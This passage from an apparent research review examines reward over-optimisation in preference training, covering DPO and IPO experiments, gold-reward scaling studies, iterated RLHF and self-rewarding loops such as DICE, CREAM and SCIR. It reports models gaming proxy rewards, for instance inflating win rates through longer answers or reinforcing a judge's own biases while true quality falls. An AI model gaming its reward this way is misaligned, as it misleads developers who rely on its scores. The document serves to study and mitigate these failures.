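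IPO moved less far at the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation, showing little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. This fits the earlier argument that IPO sets a finite target for each pair. Model size also mattered more than it did for Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further under the same settings and got worse almost immediately. In DPO the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller proxy, which may explain the difference.

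Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't establish the curve's exact shape.

#### Training statistics do not show the peak

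Rafailov and colleagues measured how accurately each model's implicit reward picked the preferred summary in the dataset. Among models of the same size, neither this accuracy nor the training loss had a discernible relationship with the win rate. This is the most worrying result for self-labelling, because in a loop that uses the implicit reward to label new pairs, a developer could see good accuracy on the original data during training while the model's summaries were getting worse.

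Response length explains part of the failure. Rafailov and colleagues found that length predicted a response's implicit reward better in small models and in models with a tight KL budget. They hypothesise that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest features of the preferred responses. If so, a tight KL budget, despite its benefits, may push the model towards crude rules such as "longer is better". Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the curve of win rate against KL but didn't remove the fall in win rate.

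In a small experiment, Rafailov and colleagues built a tree in which each path stands for a response. They trained a small network on three of the paths, and then on one preference between two of those three. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that appeared in neither the initial training data nor the preference data. The probability of the preferred path often fell too. The results varied widely between repetitions, as expected when many different policies fit the data equally well. In a self-labelling loop, those unseen responses would enter the next round's samples, and the model would judge them with no outside labels on similar responses to correct it.

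### A larger gold model and more comparisons

The 2022 experiments used models that are small by today's standards, and they did not produce a clean law for how the gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues returned to that question in 2026, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model from Nvidia's Nemotron family and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

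The researchers took 1,000 prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot comparison site and sampled 600 responses to each from a Qwen3 4B model. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and measured the gold reward of the best-of-N choice for N up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

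For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold gain at any N. Their theorem, given in the previous section, predicts that this peak grows with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A straight line in √log M explained 97–99% of the variation between proxies trained on noise-free labels. For the smallest proxy under best-of-N, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

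This growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%. The experiment does not settle the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well (99.0%), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted better when the labels were noise-free. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the curve combines the benefit of more labels with that of more varied prompts.

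They tested the effect of noise by sampling each label from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of the labels. The fit weakened only slightly, to between 94.7% and 96.3%. This is more reassuring about careless human labellers than about a model's own labels. Bradley–Terry noise falls mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, and the errors are independent, so they tend to cancel as data accumulates. A self-judging model biased towards confident wording would make the same error on every pair where the bias applied, including pairs with a large difference in quality.

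Two features of the design limit what it can show about training. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best N for each proxy, so a developer would need to know exactly when to stop to match the reported gains. They also never trained a policy. Besides best-of-N, they reweighted the 8,192 responses by the exponential of the proxy score, which imitates the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective, and got nearly the same fit. But both methods can only choose among responses that the starting model wrote. Rafailov and colleagues found that a trained policy starts writing kinds of responses that the starting model would almost never produce.

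### Repeated rounds with new gold labels

All the experiments so far train one proxy or one policy once. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what would happen if developers collected new labels and trained a new proxy every round. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that the distances add up, and that a and b stay the same. Adding the gains gives

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

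The extra term, b d log k, is the benefit of having a new proxy for each round. With the made-up coefficients and a total KL of 55 nats, four rounds would raise the gain from 0.74 to 1.76. The term depends entirely on the new labels. If the second round reuses the first round's proxy, the policy continues along the same curve, and dividing the run into rounds has no benefit.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their experiments are the closest controlled study of a model repeatedly trained on its own preferences, with the crucial difference that a gold model supplied new labels in every round. They borrowed much of their set-up from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024), which studied a single round.

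The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for preference training, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the same project. In each of four rounds, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. A new proxy learned from these choices, and PPO then trained the policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds and one with four.

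In the first round, the gold reward collapsed at high KL, falling below the starting model's level of zero beyond about 200 nats. When each policy restarted from the starting model, the average gold reward stayed positive even at high KL by the fourth round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every variant.

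#### Pooling the data

Wolf and colleagues compared training each new proxy on all the labelled pairs so far, on only the latest pairs, and on a fixed total number of pairs sampled from every round. Using all the pairs gave the highest gold reward, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. The other two methods did somewhat worse, but both greatly improved on the first round.

Pooling has two advantages that this comparison doesn't separate. By the fourth round, the pooled proxy had four times as many labels, and they covered responses from every stage of training. Gao and colleagues had already found that more labels reduce over-optimisation. The variant with only the latest pairs helps to separate the two advantages, because it had no more labels in round four than in round one. Its improvement must therefore have come from labels on the kind of responses that trained policies produce.

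A self-labelling loop can follow the same procedure without gaining its benefit. When the policy has found a kind of response that the judge overrates, new gold labels mark those responses as losers, but the judge labels them as winners again.

#### Combining the reward models

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old proxies and combining them by averaging their scores, averaging their weights into a single network, or taking the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or the weights did about as well as using only the latest proxy. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest one both improved considerably, and by the fourth round they did nearly as well as pooling the data.

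This suggests that old judges are useful only when they are accurate enough for their disagreements to reflect real labelling errors. For self-labelling, a developer could keep each round's model as a judge and accept a pair only when all the judges agree. However, Wolf and colleagues trained each proxy on separate gold labels. Successive self-judges learn from earlier judges' labels, so they probably share more of their errors.

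#### Restarting the policy

The starting point had the largest effect on whether training succeeded. Restarting from the original model every round was the most reliable option, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. A policy that had over-optimised in the second round did not recover in the third or fourth, when its average gold reward did not rise above zero even though the gold model kept supplying new labels. When Wolf and colleagues sampled the data in the same way but restarted from the original model, the results improved every round.

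They attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. After long training, the policy gives most of its probability to a few responses. PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, so even an accurate reward can't promote good ones that it no longer writes.

They also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights. This policy improved steadily, and more so with the larger proxies, but did not quite match a full restart within four rounds. The seeds that had over-optimised most severely did not recover with it.

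The KL penalty had almost no effect on these results. Its weight was 0.0001, so moving 200 nats from the reference reduced the reward by only 0.02. Policies that continued from earlier weights also had a moving reference, because the penalty applied to distance from the round's initial policy. The comparison therefore changes the starting point and the reference together, and it shows the value of returning to the original weights more clearly than that of any penalty. Experiments covered later also test restarting for models that train on their own preferences.

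The prediction of Gao and colleagues did not hold for either way of starting a round. Their formula assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped and gains as much in each round as in the first. Policies that continued did not improve, while policies that restarted repeated the same optimisation with a better proxy and gained less each time.

#### When retraining the judge changes nothing

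Wolf and colleagues describe an ideal end point for the process. A reward model is performatively stable if optimising a policy against it, collecting new labels on that policy's responses and retraining would produce the same reward model. With gold labels this is a good sign, because even the responses that best exploit the reward model do not change it when it is retrained on them. The process is not guaranteed to reach this point, since a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy.

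Stability is much weaker evidence of accuracy when a model labels its own data, because labels that have stopped changing may be correct or merely self-consistent. For example, the exact algebra shows that under a fixed reference with soft labels, the implicit reward reproduces itself after one round whether or not it was any good.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to combine a gold reward model with a policy that labels its own pairs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* is close to this. It uses a frozen gold evaluator and trains proxy judges whose preferences could be used for DPO, but the judge and the policy are separate models. Mathematics problems with known answers can also provide a true reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a Llama model's performance on such problems fell while the reward it generated for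 itself rose, but that reward came from majority votes and confidence scores, not preference pairs.

The experiment would need few new parts. A gold model would label one set of pairs, and the policy would train on them with DPO. After that round, the experiment would split into four branches that differ only in who labels the new pairs:

- The gold model, as in the work of Wolf and colleagues.
- The first round's implicit reward, frozen.
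- The latest policy's implicit reward, updated every round as Chen and colleagues do in DICE.
- A coin toss, to show how far DPO moves a policy when the labels carry no information.

Each branch would run once with the starting model as a fixed reference and once with a moving reference. The researchers would plot the gold reward and the policy's own score against total KL from the starting model, and use the gold model to check a sample of each round's labels. The check should record which pairs the judge gets wrong as well as how many, because some pairs affect a DPO update more than others. The gold model should also come from a different family from the policy, since related models might share a bias that the gold model would fail to reveal.

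The most informative comparison would be between the frozen and updated implicit rewards. With a moving reference and exact optimisation, the two would follow the same path, because each round's implicit reward reproduces the first. A higher gold reward from the updated judge at the same KL would suggest that the network was generalising usefully from its own labels, while a lower one would suggest that errors were compounding from round to round, as expected from the algebra for imperfect fits. The branch with gold labels would show how much of any shortfall could be recovered with new outside labels.

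The researchers could also measure how much gold reward is lost when a checkpoint is chosen without access to it. For each run, they would compare the highest gold reward with the gold reward at the checkpoint where the policy's own score was highest. If the two were usually close, a developer could rely on the model's own score to decide when to stop training.

Computing time does not seem to be the obstacle. Four rounds of Wolf and colleagues' set-up took about 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor, plus 18 hours for scoring by the gold model. At that rate, eight seeds for each of the eight conditions would take roughly 3,400 processor-hours. Testing a prompted judge like the one in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* would require a larger model and more computing time, because a policy with 410 million parameters is probably too small to follow a grading prompt.

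## Experiments in which the model labels its own training pairs

Researchers have run the self-labelling loop on models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They measured quality with another language model as judge, or with test questions that have known answers, rather than with a gold reward model. The two kinds of measurement sometimes give conflicting results about whether later rounds help.

### A prompted judge on Llama 2 70B

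Yuan and colleagues report three iterations. The first is the supervised fine-tuning described earlier, and the other two are preference rounds that use DPO with β = 0.1, on 3,964 and then 6,942 self-labelled pairs. The model graded each answer three times, and the winner in each pair was the answer with the higher average grade.

The training loop relied on two models besides the one being trained. Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared checkpoints every 200 steps, which helped the researchers decide when to stop each round early.

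| | Before preference training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

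The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and GPT-4 is known to favour longer ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. In their own blind comparison of answers to 50 instructions, the later models beat the baseline by wider margins. This is useful evidence that doesn't rely on GPT-4, but the sample is small and people may favour long answers too.

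Accuracy on the two tests with known answers fell slightly in each round, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to training prompts largely unrelated to such tests. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change. Even on AlpacaEval, the model gained least in mathematics and logical reasoning, so they concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also finds earlier self-rewarding methods weak at mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

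The rise in judging accuracy is the most interesting result, because no grading examples entered the two preference rounds, but it is small. The supervised grading examples had already raised accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two self-labelled rounds added three points on a test set of 541 examples. During those rounds, the judge has to rank the model's own latest answers, which had more than doubled in length. The test doesn't measure how well the judge does that, because it uses human-written answers that people had ranked.

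### What a model-judged benchmark can show

Most of the evidence in this section comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A change of one or two points between rounds is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

Length is a larger problem. A later version of the benchmark reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Zhou and colleagues ran the prompted-judge loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct and recorded both figures:

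| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Average length (characters) | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The model's raw win rate rose in every round, but its length-controlled win rate rose once and then fell most of the way back. The two-round result on Llama 2 70B uses the raw rate because the length-controlled version did not yet exist, so we can't tell whether that model's length-controlled rate would have kept rising or fallen back.

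Length control corrects only for length. If GPT-4 also gives higher ratings to answers with headings or a confident tone, a model that learns to use them will still score higher. The problem is worse when GPT-4 also influenced the training labels, because the benchmark then partly measures how well the model has learned GPT-4's preferences.

The main results of these studies also do not include the average score the model gives itself or its KL divergence from the starting model. When a benchmark score falls, readers can therefore tell that later rounds did harm, but not whether the model's own score was still rising or how far the model had moved.

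### Feeding back the implicit reward

The method closest to the loop in the exact algebra is DICE. As described earlier, Chen and colleagues start from a DPO-trained model and pair the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses to each prompt. The full score includes a length penalty:

β log(π_latest(y|x)/π_previous(y|x)) − α|y|,

where |y| is the response's length in characters. A fraction γ of the training pairs comes from the original UltraFeedback data, a technique called experience replay, and the rest are new. DPO then trains the latest policy for 300 steps on about 9,600 pairs, with that same policy as the reference.

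Chen and colleagues applied this to Zephyr 7B and a Llama 3 8B model, and compared it with a loop in which the model is prompted to grade its own answers. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Implicit reward (DICE) | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |
| Zephyr 7B | Prompted judge | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
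| Llama 3 8B | Implicit reward (DICE) | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompted judge | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |

The first round produced most of the gain. More training on the old pairs did not produce a similar gain. When Chen and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback pairs alone, updating the reference model each round, Zephyr's score fell from 13.40% after one round to 4.58% after two.

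This result departs from the exact algebra. Under exact optimisation with a moving reference, the original labels and the implicit reward would move the policy along the same path, since both represent the same r. The difference must come from something the algebra leaves out, most likely coverage. The old pairs contain responses written by other models, while the new ones contain responses the policy itself is likely to produce, including its current mistakes.

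#### Why the labels favour long answers

Before any correction, the winners in DICE's first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues suggest that preference training picks up a bias towards length from annotators who like long answers. But in the original pairs, from UltraFeedback, winners and losers had nearly the same length, so those pairs can't easily explain a gap that large.

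Part of the length bias may be built into the implicit reward. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. When the latest policy writes the response, the expected log-ratio of the next token is the KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions, which is never negative. Each additional token therefore adds to the reward on average, whether or not it improves the answer. At 0.02 nats per token, an extra 250 tokens, or about 1,000 characters, would add 5 nats. Chen and colleagues do not make this argument, but it fits their finding that the prompted judge's labels needed no length correction.

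Their remedy is to choose α so that winners and losers have about the same average length. A value of 0.023 reduced the gap from 1,031 characters to −21. They then tested the penalty and the replayed pairs separately, in one round on Zephyr:

| Share of original pairs | Length penalty α | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
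| None | 0.023 | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| None | 0.046 | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |
| Half | None | 15.92% | 19.08% | 2,600 |
| Half | 0.023 | 19.03% | 17.67% | 1,848 |
| Half | 0.046 | 14.91% | 10.80% | 1,185 |

With neither correction, training Zephyr on its implicit reward raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.6 points over the starting model, while the raw win rate rose by 4.7 points. Doubling the penalty made the answers short but also removed most of the gain.

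Replay improved little on the penalty alone in the first round, but it helped in the second. Without replayed pairs, Zephyr's second round brought no improvement on the 18.88% it scored after the first. With half the pairs replayed, its best score was 20.71%. Llama 3 depended less on replay, scoring 26.93% without it and 27.55% when a tenth of the pairs were replayed. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model generates better data and so needs fewer of the original pairs.

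#### How far to trust the gains

Chen and colleagues chose both β and γ by their effect on AlpacaEval 2.0, so the reported scores on that benchmark are somewhat optimistic. They then used the same settings on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, with Mistral Large as the judge. Over two rounds, Zephyr's score rose from 10.2% to 18.5% and Llama 3's from 22.3% to 39.1%, so tuning to one benchmark or to GPT-4's judgements cannot explain all of the improvement.

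The evidence that the implicit reward labels well is weaker. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 65.6% for a reward model trained on 555,000 comparisons, but with 500 pairs the random error in each figure is about two points. The pairs also came from DICE's own training set, which pairs the responses with the highest and lowest scores. The implicit reward distinguishes most clearly between such responses, which gives it an advantage over the other reward models.

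Both models lost nearly seven points in the third round, far more than random error would explain, and ended only slightly better than they started. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts in every round and suspect that new ones would reduce the drop, although they did not test this. Llama 3 also lost five points in the third round with a prompted judge, so the cause is probably not specific to the implicit reward. Accumulating label errors, over-optimisation of a fixed error and overfitting to the prompts would each produce a similar drop.

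### Labels that record too much confidence

Small differences in quality between answers probably cause some label errors. Even if two answers are equally good, the model must label one the winner, and DPO treats that label as certain. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the main weakness of self-rewarding in models with about 7 billion parameters.

The plain self-rewarding loop ranks five responses per prompt by log(π_t/π_0), where π_0 is the starting model. The first labels come from π_1, which differs from π_0 only by supervised fine-tuning on about 3,400 examples. These labels therefore reflect which responses the fine-tuning made more likely, and they use no preference data. DICE has a better starting point because its first implicit reward comes from a DPO run on preference data.

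These experiments measured accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers, covering science, everyday social situations and school mathematics, which avoids the problems of a model-judged benchmark. The longest run lasted five preference rounds on Llama 3.

| Average accuracy, Llama 3 | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
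| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

This is the clearest evidence that an uncorrected loop can do lasting damage. Without correction, the model improved slightly in the first round, declined slowly over the next two, and then declined quickly. By the end, its accuracy on GSM8K had dropped from 78% to 59%. The weaker Llama 2 7B began to decline in the first round and fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds.

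The paper's formulas use the same fixed π_0 as the reference for both the implicit reward and the DPO loss, but this evidently did not stop the decline. That agrees with the earlier result that, with hard labels, the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite gap, whatever the reference.

#### How the correction works

CREAM replaces the hard label with a soft one. The latest policy and its predecessor both rank the five responses to a prompt, and the consistency C is the proportion of pairs that they put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss for each pair is then

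C × (DPO loss) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss with winner and loser exchanged).

Training widens the gap between the winner's and loser's log-ratios until the winner's probability under the implicit reward reaches C. At C = 0.92 and β = 0.1, this happens at a gap of about 24 nats. With hard labels, training never stops widening the gap.

In the plain loop, successive policies ranked only 39% and then 46% of pairs the same way, below the 50% expected from two unrelated rankings. With the correction, agreement reached 92% by the second round. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of more reliable labels. But successive policies will also agree if little has changed between them or if they make the same errors. For example, a bias towards confident wording that lasted from round to round would produce a high C, and the loss would then reinforce it almost as strongly as ordinary DPO does.

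The first round casts further doubt on the explanation. According to the paper's breakdown of its training samples, the average C in that round was 0.39. At that value, the exchanged labels carry more weight than the original ones, so the loss trains the policy to favour the responses marked as losers. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points, and that gain did not come from the policy learning to prefer the responses it had ranked highest.

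Simpler ways of weakening the labels also helped a little. After two rounds on Llama 3, the plain loop scored 80.7%. Multiplying the DPO loss by a quarter and using a fixed soft label each gave 81.3%, and a penalty on the difference between the two responses' probability ratios gave 81.8%. CREAM scored 83.4%, which suggests that measuring consistency adds something beyond weakening the training signal overall. However, CREAM's ranking accuracy was never above 70%, so the correction seems to limit the harm from bad labels more than it makes the labels accurate.

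Wang and colleagues also prove that the uncorrected procedure converges. Choosing the labels that best fit the current policy lowers the loss, and training on those labels lowers it again. Because the loss cannot go below zero, it must level off. The proof treats the responses as fixed, though each round samples new ones. More importantly, a low loss here means that the policy fits its own labels, which can happen while accuracy falls, as it did in the plain loop.

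### Two judges that must agree

CREAM compares judges from different rounds. Zhou and colleagues' method, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), compares two judges inside the same model, the grading prompt and the implicit reward, and uses their disagreement during training. As reported earlier, the two disagreed on about half of newly generated pairs.

At every training step, both judges estimate the probability that one response is better than the other. If one judge's confidence exceeds 70%, an extra loss pulls the other towards its estimate. DPO trains only on pairs where the two agree on the winner, and the labels are recomputed as the model changes. The grading prompt has two wordings, and each is used with the responses in both orders because a judge's choice can depend on which response comes first. Later rounds also subtract a length penalty.

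On Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 14.5%, 18.5% and 24.9% over three rounds. No other loop in this section gained more in its third round than in either of the first two. With the prompted judge alone, the rate peaked at 12.6% and then returned to its starting value. With the implicit reward alone, it reached 14.2%.

Selecting pairs on which the two judges agree seems to give better labels at first. On RewardBench, a public set of pairs with known preferences, the prompted judge in the ordinary Mistral 7B loop was right only about half the time. Zhou and colleagues found higher accuracy on pairs where the two judges agreed, even in models that had not been trained for agreement.

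However, a model trained to make the two judges agree can do so by giving both the same fault. Accuracy on the agreed pairs rose over the rounds for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is some evidence that this did not happen. But three rounds may be too few for the problem to appear, since most of the harm from the plain loop in the CREAM experiments came in rounds four and five.

The parts of SCIR overlap considerably. Starting again from the second-round model, Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round with one component removed at a time. The score fell from 24.9% to 22.7% without the agreement loss, and to 22.4% without the filter on pairs. Both versions still gained about four points in that round, so neither component is essential on its own.

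The gains also did not extend to questions with known answers. GSM8K accuracy was 36.6% before training and 36.5% after three rounds, and MMLU accuracy was similarly flat. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate and to prompts that were largely unrelated to either test. The model may well have become a better conversational assistant, but the evidence for that comes from GPT-4's judgements, and the model's average answer had doubled in length.

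### Winners and losers that become alike

A loop can also stall because its good and bad answers become too similar. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, followed a prompted-judge loop on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini grade the training pairs. Over four rounds, the grade gap between the winning and losing answers shrank to a ninth of its original size.

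They trace the effect through the gradient of the DPO loss, which for each pair is a weight multiplied by

∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x).

If the model represents the two responses in nearly the same way, the two terms nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the difference between the terms is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. The constant depends on the pair, so the bound does not determine how quickly training weakens.

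A fading gradient alone would gradually stop the loop without making the model worse. But a narrower gap also makes labels less accurate, which connects this account with the one in CREAM. If the judge's error in comparing two answers has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the judge picks the better answer almost every time when the true gap is 1.8 points, but only 66% of the time when it is 0.2 points. With a moving reference, DPO begins each round by weighting all these pairs equally, so wrong labels initially affect the model as much as right ones.

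The proposed remedy changes both answers in each pair. The current model grades seven of its own answers and seven from the model before preference training, and the lowest-graded answer becomes the loser. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model. If this temporary model writes an answer with a higher grade than the current winner, that answer replaces the winner. The original policy then trains on the revised pairs, and the temporary model is discarded.

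| Length-controlled win rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Losers from the initial model as well | 8.7% | 14.4% | 21.0% | 24.8% | 25.7% |
| Both changes | 8.7% | 20.5% | 27.9% | – | – |

Each round of the full method includes two DPO runs, so its two rounds take about as much compute as four rounds of the other methods. With equal compute, using older rejected responses accounts for most of the improvement. Accuracy on tests with known answers also rose, but by less. On GSM8K, it rose from 53.0% to 55.0% with the plain loop and to 56.3% with both changes.

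Using old answers as losers trains the policy to make the starting model's answers less likely, which pushes it away from that model. Replaying original data, as DICE does, has the opposite effect. Using old answers this way also rewards any feature that distinguishes new answers from old ones, whether or not it is useful. Answers from the full method were about 10% longer than those from the plain loop, which may be a mild example. Wang and colleagues ran the full method for only two rounds, too few to show whether this becomes a problem.

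The plain loop in this experiment kept improving on AlpacaEval for four rounds, even as the gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank. Its Arena-Hard score peaked in the third round. It did much better than the plain loops of Chen and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues, which used models of similar size. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues trained the judge on 1,871 examples graded by GPT-4o, keeping only those whose grades matched the existing rankings.

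Model size also affected the gains. In the best round of each run, the plain loop raised Llama 3.2 3B from 3.0% to 3.4% and Llama 3.1 70B from 20.0% to 35.6%. The full method raised the 3B model to 3.4% and the 70B model to 38.7%. A model that grades poorly gains little from either version, and the 70B model did well without the correction.

### Loops with outside labels also level off

To test whether a plateau means the model has learned all it can from its own judgement, we need to run the same loop with labels from another source. Four of the studies do this, and the table gives round-by-round results for three of them.

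| Study and model | Source of labels | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Gemma 2B | Implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% | – |
| | Separate reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Prompted judge | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| | Implicit reward | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| | Outside reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
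| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 (CREAM) | Implicit reward | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | – |
| | Outside reward model and known answers | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 2 (CREAM) | Implicit reward | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% | – |
| | Outside reward model and known answers | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% | – |

The Gemma and Mistral figures are length-controlled win rates, and those for the two Llama models are average accuracy on questions with known answers.

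Lin and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the same UltraFeedback pairs that had trained the policy, then compared using that model and using the policy's own reward to label responses to a new set of prompts. The separate reward model gave better results, but both loops had nearly stopped improving by the second round. With the separate model's labels, Llama 3 lost a point of accuracy in its second round. A plateau after two or three rounds may therefore come from the small number of new prompts, the limits of the model, or repeated DPO itself, rather than from self-labelling.

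The mathematics scores support the last of these. In the second round on Llama 3, GSM8K accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.0% with outside labels, even though those labels made use of the correct answers, and from 78.0% to 77.5% with the model's own. Part of the decline that seems to come from bad labels in a self-rewarding loop may therefore come from training repeatedly with DPO.

The labels still matter a great deal when the model's own judgement is poor. Two runs of Llama 2 used the same procedure and prompts but different labellers, and they finished 19 points apart. The model's decline under self-labelling therefore cannot be a general effect of repeated DPO.

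The Gemma result also bears on how well the implicit reward generalises. Lin and colleagues had found it less accurate than a separate reward model on unfamiliar prompts and responses. Razin and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on surface wording. In the loop, that weakness lowered Gemma's score by 2.5 points in the first round, and the second round did not make up the loss. DICE avoids part of the problem because it takes its prompts from the original preference data and updates the implicit reward along with the policy.

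An outside reward model does not always label better, however. SCIR's self-made labels led to a win rate of 24.9% on Mistral 7B, compared with 15.9% for labels from Skywork-Reward-8B, a strong public reward model. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the outside model had never trained on responses like those the policy was producing. The comparison is not quite even, because SCIR also relabels its pairs during training and penalises length, while the loop with the outside model does neither. Wang and colleagues made a closer comparison in their work on Temporal Self-Rewarding by changing only the judge. In their plain loop, an outside judge with 6 billion parameters did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B judging itself, and one with 13 billion did clearly better.

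## Experiments that change the reference model or the starting point

Before each new round, a developer chooses a reference model for the KL term, a set of weights to start training from, and a source of rejected responses. Papers often change all three together. In DICE, the latest policy is the reference model and the starting point, and it also supplies the rejected responses, except in the replayed pairs. A developer could instead continue from the latest weights while penalising distance from the original model, or go back to the original weights and use the latest policy only to write the preferred answers.

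Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the reference model during training and changed nothing else. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, started with a loop that kept the model close only to the latest policy, then added a penalty on distance from the starting model. Roe and colleagues compared continuing from the latest weights with restarting, which in their set-up also changed the reference model.

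| Experiment | Reference for the KL term | Weights at the start of a round | Rejected responses | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Recent copy of the policy | Latest | Fixed dataset | People or other models |
| Tang and colleagues | Latest policy and starting model | Latest | None (each sample gets a score) | Small outside model |
| *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* | Mixture of latest policy and starting model | Latest | None (each sample gets a score) | Large outside model |
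| Roe and colleagues, continued | Latest policy | Latest | Initial model | Latest policy's answer always wins |
| Roe and colleagues, restarted | Initial model | Initial | Initial model | Latest policy's answer always wins |

In none of these experiments does the model judge its own answers, so applying the results to self-labelling takes some algebra.

### Moving the reference within a run

TR-DPO, a method from Gorbatovski and colleagues, updates the reference model during DPO training. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference at regular intervals. A soft update blends them in after every step.

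Gorbatovski and colleagues move the reference because DPO's gradient fades as the gap between winner and loser widens. If training begins by lowering the probability of both, little gradient remains to reverse the process. Moving the reference restores the gradient. This reset seemed like a hazard earlier, but it may also let training correct an earlier mistake.

They tested this on the small tree of paths that Rafailov and colleagues had used. Averaged over 100 runs, both forms of TR-DPO made the preferred paths more likely and lowered the probability of paths outside the training data, which ordinary DPO raised.

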